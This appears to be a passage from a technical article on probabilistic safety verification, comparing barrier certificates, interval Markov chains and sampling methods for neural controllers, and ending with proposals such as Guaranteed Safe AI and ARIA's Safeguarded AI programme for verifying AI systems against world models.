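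The result doesn't carry over to their method for unknown nonlinear systems, which assumes only a cap on how quickly the dynamics change between nearby points. To be safe, it enlarges the region where the system might land, which can add transitions that never appear in the data and whose lower probability bound is zero. Some of these may lead out of a set that the real system never leaves, and over an infinite horizon one such transition can reduce the guaranteed probability of safety to zero.

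### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate bounds the failure probability without dividing the state space into cells. The engineer looks for a function $B$ that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Let $\eta$ be the largest value of $B$ among the starting states, and let $\beta\ge0$ be a limit on how much $B$ can rise in one step, on average, from any safe state. Then

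$$\Pr[\text{fail within } K \text{ steps}]\ \le\ \eta+\beta K.$$

If we stop the system when it fails, the expected value of $B$ starts at no more than $\eta$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step, so after $K$ steps it is at most $\eta+\beta K$. Since $B$ is at least 1 in every failed run and never negative in the others, the failure probability can't exceed this expected value.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, compared barriers with interval Markov chains on a point moving along a line. Each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps.

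| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.828 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.839 |
| Barrier, neural network | 0.802 |
| Interval chain, cells 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Interval chain, cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.988 |

The paper lists a guarantee of only 0.001 for polynomials of degree 2, probably because of the numerical search. The function $B(x)=x^2$ satisfies all the conditions with $\eta=0.25^2=0.0625$ and $\beta=0.1^2=0.01$, so it guarantees a safety probability of $1-0.0625-0.1=0.8375$, almost as high as the guarantee for degree 16.

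The guarantee from this simple barrier falls by 0.01 with every step, reaching 0.44 after 50 steps and 0 after 94, while the true probabilities are about 0.68 and 0.42 respectively. The guarantee falls too quickly because $\beta$ allows for a possible rise in $B$ at every step of every run, including runs that have already failed.

If $\beta=0$, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon, so the failure probability is at most $\eta$ over any horizon. With $\eta<1$, such a barrier would prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that this chance is zero for a system with additive Gaussian noise that must stay in a bounded region. Every useful barrier for such a system therefore has a positive $\beta$, and its bound becomes vacuous at some finite horizon.

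The interval chain instead loses precision because, at each step, the adversary can act roughly as if the point were at the edge of its cell nearest the unsafe region. This pushes the point outwards by about half a cell on average. With cells 0.1 wide, the push adds up to about 0.5 over ten steps, and the worst starting point is only 0.75 from the boundary. With cells 0.02 wide, the total is about 0.1.

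This push grows in proportion to the horizon, while the point's random spread grows only with the square root of the horizon, so cells that are narrow enough for ten steps may be too wide for a thousand. But for any fixed horizon, Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the interval bounds approach the true probability as the cells shrink, if the transition probabilities change smoothly with the starting point. Barriers of this kind have no such guarantee in general, because a single $\beta$ has to cover the worst safe state.

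Narrow cells require a lot of computation in systems with many dimensions. The number of small optimisation problems equals the number of cells times the horizon, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. A barrier needs only one optimisation problem whatever the horizon, but that problem can also become very large in high dimensions.

### Neural controllers

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes during practice, add another difficulty because the engineer has to work out what a neural network does across whole regions of states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a controller that keeps a pendulum upright and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice by mistake.

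Their method divides the starting states into boxes and splits each box into pieces until the network picks the same action everywhere in each piece. It then calculates a box containing every state the system could reach next, and repeats the process until the deadline. The result is an ordinary MDP with exact fault probabilities, in which the adversary chooses only which piece of the current box the system is in.

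Bacci and Parker computed bounds on the probability of failure over seven steps. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes, and the cart model had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. For some of the pendulum's starting states, the upper bound was exactly 0. The method gives no lower bounds, so the width of the interval between lower and upper bounds is unknown.

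With the benchmarks' usual settings, seven steps last only 0.35 seconds for the pendulum and 0.14 seconds for the cart, whereas the training runs lasted up to 1,000 steps.

Most newer tools cover even shorter horizons. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) classify only three of the methods they compare as covering more than one step. The others check whether the controller could choose a bad action in a given set of situations. A controller can pass that test at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors build up. Methods that follow the system through time usually carry forward a set of states it might have reached, and Marzari and colleagues note that this set becomes more conservative as the horizon grows.

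Some recent work avoids this growth by sampling whole runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) defines a scenario as a random starting state and a full sequence of disturbances, and evaluates safety over a fixed operating period. A longer period means each run takes more computation, but it doesn't change the number of runs needed. As with the leak, about 28 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail.

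With this approach, an engineer needs about three million failure-free runs to show that at most one run in a million fails. The guarantee also applies only to scenarios from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so a large sample doesn't help if the simulator models the disturbances incorrectly.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines the two approaches for controllers that use camera images. Its method looks for a controller that, from most starting states, keeps every possible trajectory safe for $K$ steps. It uses a sample of starting states to justify the claim that this holds for most of them. The calculation within each run still has to cover all possibilities, so it can become looser over a longer horizon. The method also relies on a neural network to generate the images the camera would see.

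Controllers with memory are harder still, because their next action depends on an internal state as well as on what they observe. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that existing tools for them can be too conservative or give no answer, often because the tools include internal states that never occur in practice. Their method samples the internal states that the controller produces and estimates how often it misbehaves, with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

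### Verifying AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar kind of guarantee for AI systems much more generally. The approach needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The result may be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification.

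The proposal allows either a single world model or a set of them, such as an interval MDP. The model should cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, though not the whole world, and where feasible it should overestimate the range of what could happen. If the specification concerns harm that might appear years after an action, the bound has to cover those years, and small overestimates at each step can add up until the bound is vacuous.

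Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on related ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened one part of the programme beyond sound bounds to include estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit, as long as the method includes adversarial training. Such an estimate may be much tighter than a sound bound, but it can be wrong at any finite stage.

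*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's current thesis, puts less weight than before on a single system for approving powerful AI. Ammann attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of timely international agreement. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

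Imprecise probability is a small part of these plans. Ammann wants the modelling language to handle uncertainty whether or not people can express it as probabilities. The thesis lists imprecise probabilistic models as one of several ways to extend what engineers can verify, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists imprecise probability among the specialities of its theory teams.

Links between transitions would be especially important for one kind of specification in the thesis, which limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose a system already fails with an unknown probability between 0.0001 and 0.001 per step, and an AI controller adds 0.00001 to that probability. Over 1,000 steps, the failure probability is between 0.095 and 0.632 without the controller, and at most 0.636 with it. If the verifier computes these bounds separately, it can show only that the controller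 adds at most 0.54 to the failure probability. If it uses the same unknown failure rate in both cases, that limit falls to 0.009.

Ammann also lists barrier functions and supermartingales as possible certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises, like a barrier with $\beta=0$. It can therefore support a guarantee with no deadline, but only if the system has somewhere safe to end up, such as a goal or a closed set.

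The main objection concerns the world model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that finite models of robots' surroundings are faithful, and that the size of these models can grow explosively. This survey addresses such models in general rather than this proposal in particular. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more favourable and includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but it also says they are challenging to build.

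A larger uncertainty set partly answers the objection, because it is more likely to contain the true transition probabilities. But it also gives the adversary more freedom at every step, so the bounds become vacuous at a shorter horizon.
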